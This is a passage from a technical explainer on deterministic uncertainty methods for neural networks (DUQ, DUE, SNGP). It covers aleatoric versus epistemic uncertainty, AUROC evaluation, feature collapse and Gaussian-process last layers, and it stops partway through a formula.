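# Deterministic uncertainty methods (DUQ and DUE) and ambiguous points between overlapping classes

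## What it means for a classifier to be uncertain

Deterministic uncertainty methods estimate how far to trust a neural network's prediction. They need one network with fixed weights and one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network), while most rival techniques need several passes. Two of the best known methods, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before its output layer. DUQ measures how close an input's features are to a central point for each class. DUE places a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, on top of the features.

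DUQ and DUE are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, researchers working with Bitcoin and Ethereum data reported that both methods miss noisy points where the classes overlap. How serious this defect is depends on what the uncertainty score is for, because "uncertain" covers at least two conditions, and a score that is good at finding one can be bad at finding the other.

### Noise and ignorance

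A classifier takes an input x, such as an image or a row of a table, and outputs a probability for each possible class. It can output 50% for each of two classes for two different reasons, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict which side a fair coin will land on, even after watching more flips. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can look it up in a dictionary.

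The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. The word is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, so suitable further data would reduce it. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test: uncertainty is aleatoric if it remains even for someone who knows the true p(y given x), the probability of each label y for input x.

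Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of a system's uncertainty may not matter much if the system has to answer every query. The source matters once the system can decline to answer. It also matters once the system's owners can pay for more labels, because money spent labelling inherently ambiguous points is wasted.

Both definitions depend on which features were recorded, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), which counts both label noise and class overlap as aleatoric, also notes that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

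The word "suitable" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty also matters, because more data of the wrong kind may not reduce the uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with just two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that does not affect the data at 0. Uncertainty about the label at 1 is plainly epistemic, since a single example there would reveal it, yet no number of further examples at 0 reduces it. If a small fraction of the training data falls at 1, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but Young proves that the number of examples required grows in proportion to one over that fraction.

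This matters for DUQ and DUE because they are meant to detect inputs that the training source rarely or never produces. An input unlike those the model was trained on is usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

### Two classes on a line

A small example makes the conflict between the two kinds of uncertainty exact. Let the input be a single number x, and let two classes be equally common. Values from class 1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1), and values from class 2 follow N(1,1). Bayes' rule then gives

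p(class 2 given x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

The best possible classifier picks class 2 whenever x is positive. It still errs about 16% of the time, because some class 2 values fall below zero and some class 1 values fall above it. A larger classifier cannot reduce this error. The stretch around zero is the overlap region, the part of input space where two or more classes are each reasonably likely.

| x | Density of the data | p(class 2 given x) | Entropy of the class probabilities (nats) |
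|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | 0.999994 | 0.00008 |

Entropy, in the last column, is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It equals minus the sum of p ln p over the classes. With two classes, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, reached when each class has a probability of 50%.

At x = 0 the classes are tied, and the data are denser there than anywhere else. At x = 6 class 2 looks almost certain, but the density is below one millionth, and a value of 6 or more occurs about once in seven million draws. A score based on the class probabilities therefore ranks 0 as the most uncertain input and 6 as very safe, while a score that treats low density as uncertainty ranks 6 as more uncertain than 0. Moving away from zero in either direction lowers both the density and the entropy, so the two scores rank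 all inputs in opposite orders.

Neither score is wrong. The near-certainty at 6 is correct only because the example stipulates how the classes are distributed everywhere. Someone learning the classes from ten thousand data points would almost surely have none near 6. If there were a third class near 6 but the training data didn't include it, the fitted formula would be the same and would give the same confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches this situation for an idealised two-class problem, in which a point far from the training data gets probability 1 for one class if we ignore uncertainty about the fitted function.

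Real networks behave similarly. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues conclude in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs from the training distribution, because p(y | x) is undefined where x has probability zero.

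The perfect reversal depends on how close together the classes are. If their means are at −3 and 3 instead, the density halfway between them drops to 0.004, about 45 times lower than at the means. A low-density score would then flag the ambiguous midpoint, though only about one point in 740 falls on the wrong side of it. Whether a density or distance score detects ambiguity therefore depends partly on how densely the data fill the space between the classes.

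### Testing a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel set out two tasks that researchers still use to judge uncertainty scores. Misclassification detection tests whether a model's wrong predictions receive higher uncertainty than its right ones. OOD detection tests whether unfamiliar inputs receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Hofman and colleagues separate the two tasks in their benchmark, using total uncertainty to decide which cases a model should refuse to answer and epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs.

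The usual metric for both tasks is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives (errors or OOD inputs) that are flagged against the share of negatives that are flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that the score ranks a random positive above a random negative. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score ranks negatives above positives more often than the reverse.

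Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline, with low values counting as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 for finding errors and 0.95 for telling those photographs from pictures of scenes in another collection. A method with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because AUROC does not account for how rare the positives are. Only about 5% of the CIFAR-10 predictions were wrong, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged cases are errors, was 0.43.

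In the two-class example, with the best possible classifier, entropy has an AUROC of about 0.80 for detecting misclassifications. Low density has an AUROC of about 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. When the task is instead to detect OOD inputs at x = 6, low density has an AUROC of almost exactly 1 and entropy almost exactly 0. An AUROC for a model's "uncertainty" therefore means very little unless the task and the score are specified.

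### Ambiguous inputs and contrary labels

The entropy in the example is computed from the true class probabilities, with no estimation error, yet the figure of 0.80 is well below 1. The shortfall comes from a common confusion over the term "noisy points", which can mean two things.

An ambiguous input lies where the classes overlap, such as x = 0 or a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, so the difficulty is visible in the input. An example has a contrary label when its input looks typical of one class but it carries the label of the other. At x = 2 the probability of class 2 is 0.982, so about 18 of every 1,000 points there belong to class 1, though their inputs look no different from the rest. An annotator who accidentally mislabels a clear image produces the same kind of example.

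No score computed from the input alone can pick out these 18 points. Such a score is a function s(x), so points with the same x get the same score whatever their labels. Within the group at x = 2, the contrary points and their correctly labelled neighbours all tie, and the AUROC between them is 0.5. A larger network, an ensemble or a Gaussian process would give the same result, as long as the label is not one of the inputs. Exact ties are rare in real data, but the obstacle remains because the label is a draw from p(y given x), and x contains no information about the result of the draw beyond these probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that even full knowledge of this distribution does not normally single out one outcome.

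A score can estimate how often the likelier class is wrong near a given x, which is half the time at 0 and 1.8% of the time at 2. No function of x can do better than ranking inputs by this frequency. Entropy gives the same ranking in the example, so 0.80 is the highest value any such score can reach. About one in seven of the best classifier's errors occurs below −1 or above 1, where its confidence is at least 88% and well calibrated.

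The job is much easier when the label is known. A class 1 label at x = 2 had a 1.8% chance of occurring, so anyone cleaning a training set could flag it, but the label isn't available at prediction time. Having several labels per input also helps, because a single label can't distinguish a labeling mistake from an ambiguous input. Hofman and colleagues collect datasets in which several people annotated each item, and use the split of their votes to approximate p(y given x). A lopsided vote with one dissenter suggests a clear image and a labeling mistake, while an even split suggests an ambiguous image.

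A claim that a method "misses noisy points" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of noise the test contained. If the inputs were ambiguous, another score might well have found them. But if the points had labels that contradicted those of their neighbours, no score computed from the input alone could have separated them, so the failure is not evidence against that method in particular.

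### Several predictions instead of one

The class probabilities of a single network cannot show whether a 50% probability comes from an ambiguous input or from the network's lack of knowledge. The usual way to distinguish the two is to produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. Two methods that do this are the standard comparisons for DUQ and DUE.

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, which stops units from depending too closely on one another. It is normally turned off after training. In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network T times with fresh random choices, and average the outputs. They show mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over plausible weights instead of a single best setting.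 A network that already uses dropout needs only the extra passes, not retraining.

Deep ensembles are more direct but require more computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks separately, five by default, and average their class probabilities. Every network trains on the full training set, so the networks differ only because each starts from its own random weights and sees the data in its own random order. They also tried giving each network a random resample of the data, as is common with other ensembles, and found that it hurt performance; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Near the training data, the labels lead the networks to similar predictions, and the hope is that their predictions differ elsewhere, where no labels constrain them.

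Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain why ensembles and MC dropout behave differently. Networks trained from different starting points tend to reach different solutions, whereas the thinned networks sampled by dropout all cluster around one solution. MC dropout therefore tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the data. An ensemble of five networks, however, requires five times the training, memory and computation of one.

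### Splitting the entropy

Given M predictions p₁ to p_M for one input, the usual summary starts from predictive entropy, the entropy of their average. This is high for ambiguity and for ignorance alike. To separate them, one also computes the entropy of each prediction on its own and takes the mean. The difference is the mutual information, which measures how much the predictions disagree:

mutual information = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s.

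Suppose every member of an ensemble outputs 0.5 for class 2. The average is 0.5, and the predictive entropy and each member's own entropy are both 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is 0. Now suppose the members are confident but disagree, with half outputting 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The average and the predictive entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is only 0.199, so the mutual information is about 0.495. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a three-class example in which two inputs have the same predictive entropy, 1.09, one because the classes are easily confused and the other because the predictions conflict.

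The decomposition is an old identity from information theory. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) was among the first works to apply it to Bayesian neural networks, with the mean of the individual entropies as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. These labels are now standard but contested, and the doubts are substantial enough to affect how to read comparisons between methods.

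Disagreement and ignorance are not quite the same. If nothing is known about a coin, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. That seems as ignorant as one can be, yet the mutual information is 0.193 nats, well below the 0.495 of the two confident camps. *Position* (2025) discusses this kind of problem. When only two candidate models remain, and they are certain but contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is maximal under definitions based on disagreement. Under a rival set of axioms it is near zero, on the grounds that the learner has already narrowed the candidates to two. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) goes further and argues that neither the aleatoric and epistemic parts nor their sum are suitable measures of predictive uncertainty.

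*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes a milder position that seems easier to work with. People usually want to know how far the predictive entropy would fall if the model could learn from unlimited new data. Mutual information estimates that fall, but the estimate can be poor for a model trained on finite data.

The two-class example shows that mutual information can miss an input far from the training data. Suppose five people each fit a logistic curve, the correct form for this problem, to their own sample, and their estimates of the slope, whose true value is 2, range from 1.8 to 2.2. At x = 6, where none of them has any data, their predictions for class 2 range from 0.99998 to 0.999998, so the mutual information is practically zero. More flexible models might disagree there, but the amount of disagreement would then reflect how flexible they were. Young proves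 a version of this for ensembles. In one training regime, the members' disagreement shrinks to zero while real ignorance persists. In another, it equals leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale fixed by a training setting. A score based on distance from the training data would flag x = 6 without any disagreement, provided the network's features preserve that distance.

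## DUQ: distance to class centroids

DUQ scores an input by how far its features lie from the nearest class centre, or centroid, so it doesn't need to compare several predictions. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. DUQ revives the radial basis function (RBF) networks of the 1990s, which researchers had given up because they were hard to train.

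### From features to a score

In an ordinary classifier, a feature extractor f turns the input x into a vector f(x), and a last layer, the softmax, turns that vector into class probabilities. The probabilities must sum to 1, so some class always gets a sizeable share, however strange the input.

DUQ keeps the extractor and replaces the last layer. Each class c has a matrix W_c, which the network learns, and a centroid e_c, which is a vector of n numbers. The matrix converts the features into a vector of the same length, and a kernel (a similarity function) compares the two:

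K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector, and the length scale σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. If d_c is the root-mean-square difference per coordinate between the converted features and the centroid, the formula becomes K_c = exp(−d_c²/2σ²). K_c is 1 for an input exactly on the centroid, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.011 at 3σ.

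DUQ predicts the class with the highest K_c and uses that value as its uncertainty score. The score is usually called the kernel distance, which is misleading because a high value means the input is close to a centroid and a low value means uncertainty. The K_c values don't have to sum to 1, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They can all be near zero at once, which indicates that the input fits none of the classes.

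Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

−Σ_c [y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c)].

The first term pulls the example towards its own centroid, and the second pushes it away from the others. For the labelled class, −ln K_c equals d_c²/2σ² because the logarithm cancels the exponential, so a distant example is still pulled strongly. In older RBF networks, the loss went flat for distant examples.

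For each class c, the average of this loss over many examples at the same x is smallest when K_c equals p(c given x), the fraction of those examples labeled c. A well-trained K_c should therefore behave like a class probability near the training data, but the loss doesn't constrain it far from the data.

Gradient descent trains the extractor and the matrices, while the centroids follow by a running average. After each batch, with b_c examples of class c, DUQ updates a count and a sum and divides one by the other:

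N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)b_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ W_c f(x)

e_c = m_c / N_c.

The sum runs over the batch's examples of class c. The momentum γ lies between 0.99 and 0.999, so a single batch barely moves a centroid. This prevents the centroid instability of the older networks. If the network stopped changing, each centroid would settle at the mean of its class's converted features. That mean minimises only the pulling term of the loss, because the pushing terms for the other classes' examples also depend on e_c. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe it as minimising the loss itself, and the difference is small when the classes are well separated.

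Van Amersfoort (2022) explains in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Estimation* that moving features further from the other centroids always lowers the loss a little more, so the centroids keep drifting apart. A penalty on large network weights limits this drift.

### Feature collapse and the gradient penalty

Distance is useful only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, which classification training discourages. In the two-class example, with class means at −1 and 1, suppose the only feature is x itself, scaled so that the tied point at x = 0 gets a K of 0.5 for each class. The class 2 centroid then corresponds to x = 1, and K for class 2 is 0.5^((x − 1)²).

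An input at x = 6 scores 0.00000003, so DUQ correctly flags it. But an input at x = 2 scores 0.5, the same as the tied point, although its true probability of class 2 is 0.982. The loss penalises this mismatch. A flexible network can lower the loss by flattening the feature for large x, so that inputs at 2, 3 and beyond all map close to the centroid. The input at 6 then scores near 1.

This is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort illustrates it with two clusters of points in a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points, one of which is marked with a star. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a line. The star, which was far from both clusters in the plane, lands on top of the class data, so distances along the line cannot be used to tell where it came from.

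It is less clear how much collapse is too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider a problem with two inputs in which only the sign of the first affects the label, so a classifier can ignore the second without losing accuracy. In training, the second input varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and then it takes the value 1,000. If it is a medical measurement, the model should probably report high uncertainty. If it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier was right to ignore it. The training data can't show which changes matter, so any method that keeps the features sensitive to the input has to make an assumption about this.

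The usual way to state the requirement is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network may stretch or shrink distances between inputs. In the form that Mukhoti and colleagues use, with d as the distance between inputs, every pair of inputs x and x′ must satisfy

L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ U · d(x, x′)

for two positive constants L and U. The lower limit rules out collapse. The upper limit keeps the features smooth, so that small changes in an input don't throw it across feature space.

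DUQ encourages this behaviour with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the K_c values changes with the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it applies to gradient lengths both below and above 1. A one-sided penalty applies only to lengths above 1. This enforces smoothness but permits total collapse, because a constant function is perfectly smooth.

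The reason the two-sided version helps is not well understood, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation speculative. The gradient of a single sum has only one direction at each input. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the network can satisfy the penalty and still ignore changes in the other 3,071 directions. Penalising the features directly would make more sense in theory, but it takes a lot of computation, and the less demanding random estimate they tried gave poor results on large datasets. Invertible networks, which can't map two different inputs to the same features, worked on a toy problem but needed too much memory for real images.

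The penalty also conflicts with the main loss. If every K_c equalled its class probability, the K_c values would sum to 1 throughout the training data, so the gradient of the sum would be zero and the penalty would equal λ at each point. DUQ's training therefore balances good probabilities against sensitivity, and the K_c values of a trained model need not match the class probabilities exactly.

### The original experiments

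The first test used two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and confident at any distance from it, because its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary and so disagreed little. Without the gradient penalty, or with the one-sided version, DUQ's region of certainty extended far beyond the data.

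Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes could already produce such a picture, and two moons has only two input dimensions. The result was also a little fragile. In *Machine Learning (CS282) Final Project*, two students, Gao and Zeng (2021), reran the released code and found a region to one side of the data where DUQ wrongly gave high certainty.

The main experiments tested OOD detection on images. One DUQ model learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and then had to tell those pictures from the handwritten digits of MNIST. Another learned CIFAR-10 and had to tell its photographs from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The AUROC values were:

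| Method | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio from a generative model | 0.994 | 0.930 |

At telling clothing from digits, DUQ clearly beat the ensemble, and the penalty contributed little. A small penalty raised the score by 0.007, about the size of the variation between runs, and a large one lowered it to 0.934. On photographs the penalty made a big difference, and without it DUQ did worse than a plain softmax network. The team suspects that CIFAR-10 classes are so varied internally that the network gains more by collapsing them. The penalty also lowered classification accuracy on photographs from 94.2% to 93.2%.

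Gao and Zeng obtained 0.940 and 0.916 for the two tasks, slightly below the published figures but in the same range. With a larger network, however, Mukhoti and colleagues found that DUQ did slightly worse than the entropy of an ordinary softmax network on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.937 versus 0.944). DUQ also trailed the softmax network when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 (0.859 versus 0.894) or Tiny ImageNet (0.868 versus 0.884). Its lead over a single ordinary network in 2020 therefore seems to have depended partly on which network was used. DUQ was also hard to train on bigger problems. It did not converge with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, left it out of their ImageNet tests because of memory and stability problems.

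The way van Amersfoort and colleagues chose DUQ's settings in 2020 affects how it treats ambiguous inputs. They picked the length scale with the best validation accuracy, which was 0.1 in both image experiments. They couldn't choose λ this way because accuracy tends to fall as λ grows, and tuning it on the OOD test set would have biased the evaluation. For Fashion-MNIST, they tuned λ on a third dataset, which contained letters. For CIFAR-10, they used misclassification detection, choosing the λ whose kernel distances best separated right from wrong predictions on held-out photographs. So the published CIFAR-10 model was tuned to give low scores to its own mistakes on familiar data, as well as being tested on unfamiliar data.

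They also ran a test closer to real use. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, discarded the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, counting any remaining unfamiliar image as an error. DUQ beat the ensemble on the mix of clothing and digits, even though the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%). The two performed about equally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

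Compared with an ensemble of five softmax networks, DUQ saves computation only at prediction time. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 21 seconds for a single softmax network, so five would take 105 seconds. DUQ took 103 seconds. The gradient penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference between DUQ and the single network. Once trained, DUQ was about 25% slower than a single softmax network and about four times as fast as the ensemble. It therefore suits a model that makes millions of predictions, but not one that needs constant retraining.

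### Where ambiguous inputs land

None of these experiments measured how DUQ scores inputs in an overlap region. Van Amersfoort and colleagues claim that epistemic uncertainty appears when an input is far from all centroids. They claim that aleatoric uncertainty appears when two classes are hard to tell apart, because training then places their centroids close together and maps ambiguous inputs near both. To illustrate this, they trained DUQ on two overlapping Gaussian classes. The resulting map shows lower scores, meaning more uncertainty, around zero, where the classes meet. Its colours have no numerical scale, so the map doesn't show how much lower these scores are than those in the surrounding area.

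Mukhoti and colleagues disagree, arguing that an ambiguous input falls between two centroids and, because the kernel decays exponentially, "will seem far from both". Its score would then resemble that of an OOD input. Van Amersfoort and Gal co-wrote both this paper and the DUQ paper.

Both sides expect the ambiguous input to get a low score. They differ over how low, and a short calculation can test that.

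An input that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, with p(c given x) = 0.5 for each, should have K = 0.5 for both. Solving exp(−d²/2σ²) = 0.5 gives d = σ√(2 ln 2), so the input has to be about 1.18σ from each centroid, which is quite near.

If all classes share one matrix, their centroids lie in a common space. When two centroids are 10σ apart, the midpoint is 5σ from each and scores exp(−12.5), or 0.0000037, as Mukhoti and colleagues describe. But a tied training example there has a loss of 12.5, while the lowest possible average for a tied example is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Minimizing the loss therefore strongly favors moving the centroids closer together.

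The centroids must be far enough apart that clean examples score low for the wrong class. If a clean point on its own centroid may score at most 0.01 for the other class, the centroids must be at least 3.03σ apart. Halving a distance divides the exponent by four, so the midpoint scores at most the fourth root of 0.01, or 0.32, for either class. For the midpoint to reach 0.5, the centroids can be at most 2.35σ apart, and a clean point on its own centroid then scores at least 0.06 for the wrong class.

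The balance depends on how common ambiguous points are in the training data. In a simplified model, clean points sit on their own centroids, tied points sit halfway between the two centroids, and only the distance between the centroids can vary. If 10% of the points are tied, the average loss is lowest when the midpoint scores 0.34. The best midpoint score falls to 0.21 with 1% tied and 0.12 with 0.1% tied. Even a little overlap in the training data should therefore make ambiguous points score well below clean ones but tens of thousands of times higher than 0.0000037.

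The DUQ paper has the better argument on this point, provided that the training data contain the ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues' account applies when the training set is clean and ambiguous inputs appear only after training. In that case, nothing pulls the centroids together, and the drift that the weight penalty restrains tends to separate them. An in-between input might land in the wide gap and score near zero, or land near one of the centroids and score near 1, because the loss did not constrain where the network maps such inputs.

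### Separate matrices for separate classes

DUQ gives each class its own W_c, so the classes don't share a space. *CertainNet* (2021), which adapts DUQ to object detection, describes the model as mapping every image into several high-dimensional spaces, one per class. The distance between two classes' centroids therefore has no fixed meaning, because their coordinates belong to different spaces. Describing centroids as "close together" or a point as "in between" them, on either side of the argument, relies on the simpler model in which all classes share one space.

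With a separate matrix for each class, an input's distances to the two centroids can vary independently. Suppose the features include two independent numbers, a and b, and that W₁ uses only a and W₂ uses only b. A clean class 1 input can then have a at the class 1 centroid and b far from the class 2 centroid, for scores of 1 and almost 0. A tied input can have both a and b at 1.18σ from their centroids, for scores of 0.5 and 0.5. This removes the conflict that limited the midpoint's scores to 0.32.

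Some limits remain. Each centroid is the average of its class's converted features, so if the ambiguous members of a class all lie on one side of it, other members must lie on the opposite side to balance them. The gradient penalty also pulls the K_c values away from true probabilities. A network with enough capacity can memorise its training labels and put each ambiguous training example on the centroid of whichever class it was labelled with, so similar new inputs may get misleadingly high scores. The result that K_c should equal p(c given x) holds for the average over many labels, but real datasets usually have one label per input.

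This freedom also causes a problem for unfamiliar inputs, because one input can now resemble several classes at once. An experiment by Gao and Zeng suggests that this happens. They noticed that the highest K_c alone can't distinguish an input between two centroids from one that is just as far from its nearest centroid but further from the rest, so they averaged the k highest values. The idea fits the theory well. If the K_c values behave like probabilities, the top two sum to about 1 for both a clean input and a two-way tie, while an input unlike any class should give a smaller sum.

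In a student project, apparently with one trained model per task, averaging the top two K_c values raised the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it lowered the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.864, and averaging the top four lowered it to 0.644. For the AUROC to fall this far, many SVHN pictures must have had appreciable K_c values for several classes at once, more so than the CIFAR-10 photographs. The students guess that the CIFAR-10 centroids are far apart, so the extra values add nothing, but that can't fully explain the drop. If the extra values were all close to zero, averaging would only divide every score by k, which would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

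The 2020 paper states that DUQ captures both kinds of uncertainty in practice, but Van Amersfoort softens this claim in the thesis, saying only that DUQ can capture both. The thesis adds that DUQ can place two classes' centroids together when the classes are inherently hard to distinguish, but that it can't quantify other forms of aleatoric uncertainty.

### Inputs that DUQ flags and inputs that it misses

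DUQ should flag points in an overlap between classes if the overlap is well represented in the training data and the network hasn't memorised the labels. A two-way tie scores around 0.5, or somewhat less if the geometry is tight, while most familiar inputs score close to 1. In the two-class example, a DUQ model that reached the ideal K_c values would rank inputs near the data exactly as entropy does and match entropy's AUROC of 0.80 for finding errors.

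DUQ can't show why an input scored low. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the kernel distances of the SVHN pictures were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 could therefore belong to a blurred animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, or to a house number, which is outside the classes the model was trained on. In their comparison of methods, Mukhoti and colleagues list the kernel distance as DUQ's measure of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two. The critics are therefore right about the practical consequence, although their geometric explanation is overstated.

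Not knowing why an input is uncertain matters most when someone has to choose which inputs to label, because the model could learn something from a label for the house number but probably not from one for the blurred animal.

DUQ fails to flag inputs whose features lie near a centroid. Some are unfamiliar inputs mapped there by feature collapse, which the gradient penalty reduces but does not rule out. Others are ambiguous inputs that the network has mapped close to one class's centroid by memorising labels. DUQ also misses examples with contrary labels, because it gives them the same scores as their correctly labelled neighbours. Any score computed from the input alone has this limitation.

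## DUE and SNGP: Gaussian processes on learned features

DUQ gives each class one similarity score, so an ambiguous photograph and an unfamiliar one can get the same score. A Gaussian process gives both a prediction and a variance, which measures how loosely the training data determine that prediction. DUE and SNGP (the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) both replace a network's usual last layer with a Gaussian process on the network's features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP. Anyone using these models has to choose which number to treat as the uncertainty, and the possible measures give conflicting results where classes overlap.

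### What a Gaussian process computes

A Gaussian process treats the whole function as unknown, whereas a straight-line fit has two unknowns, the slope and the intercept. The textbook chapter *Regression* describes a Gaussian process as a distribution over functions. Broderick (2026) uses Rasmussen and Williams's formal definition, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.

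A kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs go together. The usual RBF kernel has the same shape as DUQ's similarity:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²),

where l is the length scale. Suppose the function starts with mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. After one observation y with noise variance σ², the prediction at another input has

mean = k·y / (1 + σ²) and variance = 1 − k² / (1 + σ²),

where k is the kernel between the two inputs. With σ² = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the observed input, 0.67 one length scale away and 0.9999 three length scales away, where the mean is also back near 0. Far from all the data the process returns to its starting state, which makes it attractive for OOD detection.

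With n observations the variance becomes

variance = 1 − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*,

where K holds the kernel between every pair of training inputs and k* holds the kernel between the new input and each training input. The labels enter the formula for the mean but not this one.

A plain Gaussian process has two problems with photographs. Inverting the n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ steps, or about 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The distance between two images' pixels is also a poor indicator of whether they show the same thing.

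### Deep kernels and inducing points

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced DUE, pronounced "Dewey". DUE's Gaussian process kernel uses the distance between features, so it becomes a deep kernel, k(f(x), f(x′)), where f is the network up to its last layer. For classification, DUE computes each class's score with a separate Gaussian process, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

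To cut the cost, DUE summarises the training set with m inducing points, which are artificial examples placed in feature space. The model keeps a normal distribution over the function's values at these points and predicts everywhere else from them. The cost falls from n³ to about m²n. With ten inducing points on CIFAR-10, that is 5 million steps. DUE picks the starting positions by clustering the features of 1,000 random training images, and sets the starting length scale to the average distance between those features. Training then adjusts the network, the inducing points and the kernel settings together, to raise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

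ELBO = Σᵢ E_q[ln p(yᵢ | Fᵢ)] − KL(q(U) ‖ p(U)).

Here Fᵢ is the vector of class scores for example i, U is the set of function values at the inducing points, p(U) is their starting distribution, and q(U) is their fitted distribution. The first term is higher when the class scores predict the labels well, averaged over the model's uncertainty about those scores. The KL term measures how far q(U) is from p(U). The ELBO is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the probability that the model assigned to the training labels before fitting.

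At prediction time, DUE draws 32 samples of the class scores, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. The network runs only once, because all the randomness is in the last layer. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For regression, DUE uses the mean as its prediction and the variance as its uncertainty.

The earlier deep kernel models SV-DKL and GPDNN both needed pretraining with an ordinary softmax. SV-DKL also restricted the inducing points to a grid, and GPDNN reduced the features to 25 dimensions, which makes feature collapse more likely. DUE is a simplified GPDNN that keeps all 640 features of its image network and trains from scratch.

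### Why the objective merges features

These earlier models classified well but gave poor uncertainty estimates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the problem to the objective itself. For an exact Gaussian process in regression, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ ln |s(K + σ²I)| − ½ yᵀ (s(K + σ²I))⁻¹ y,

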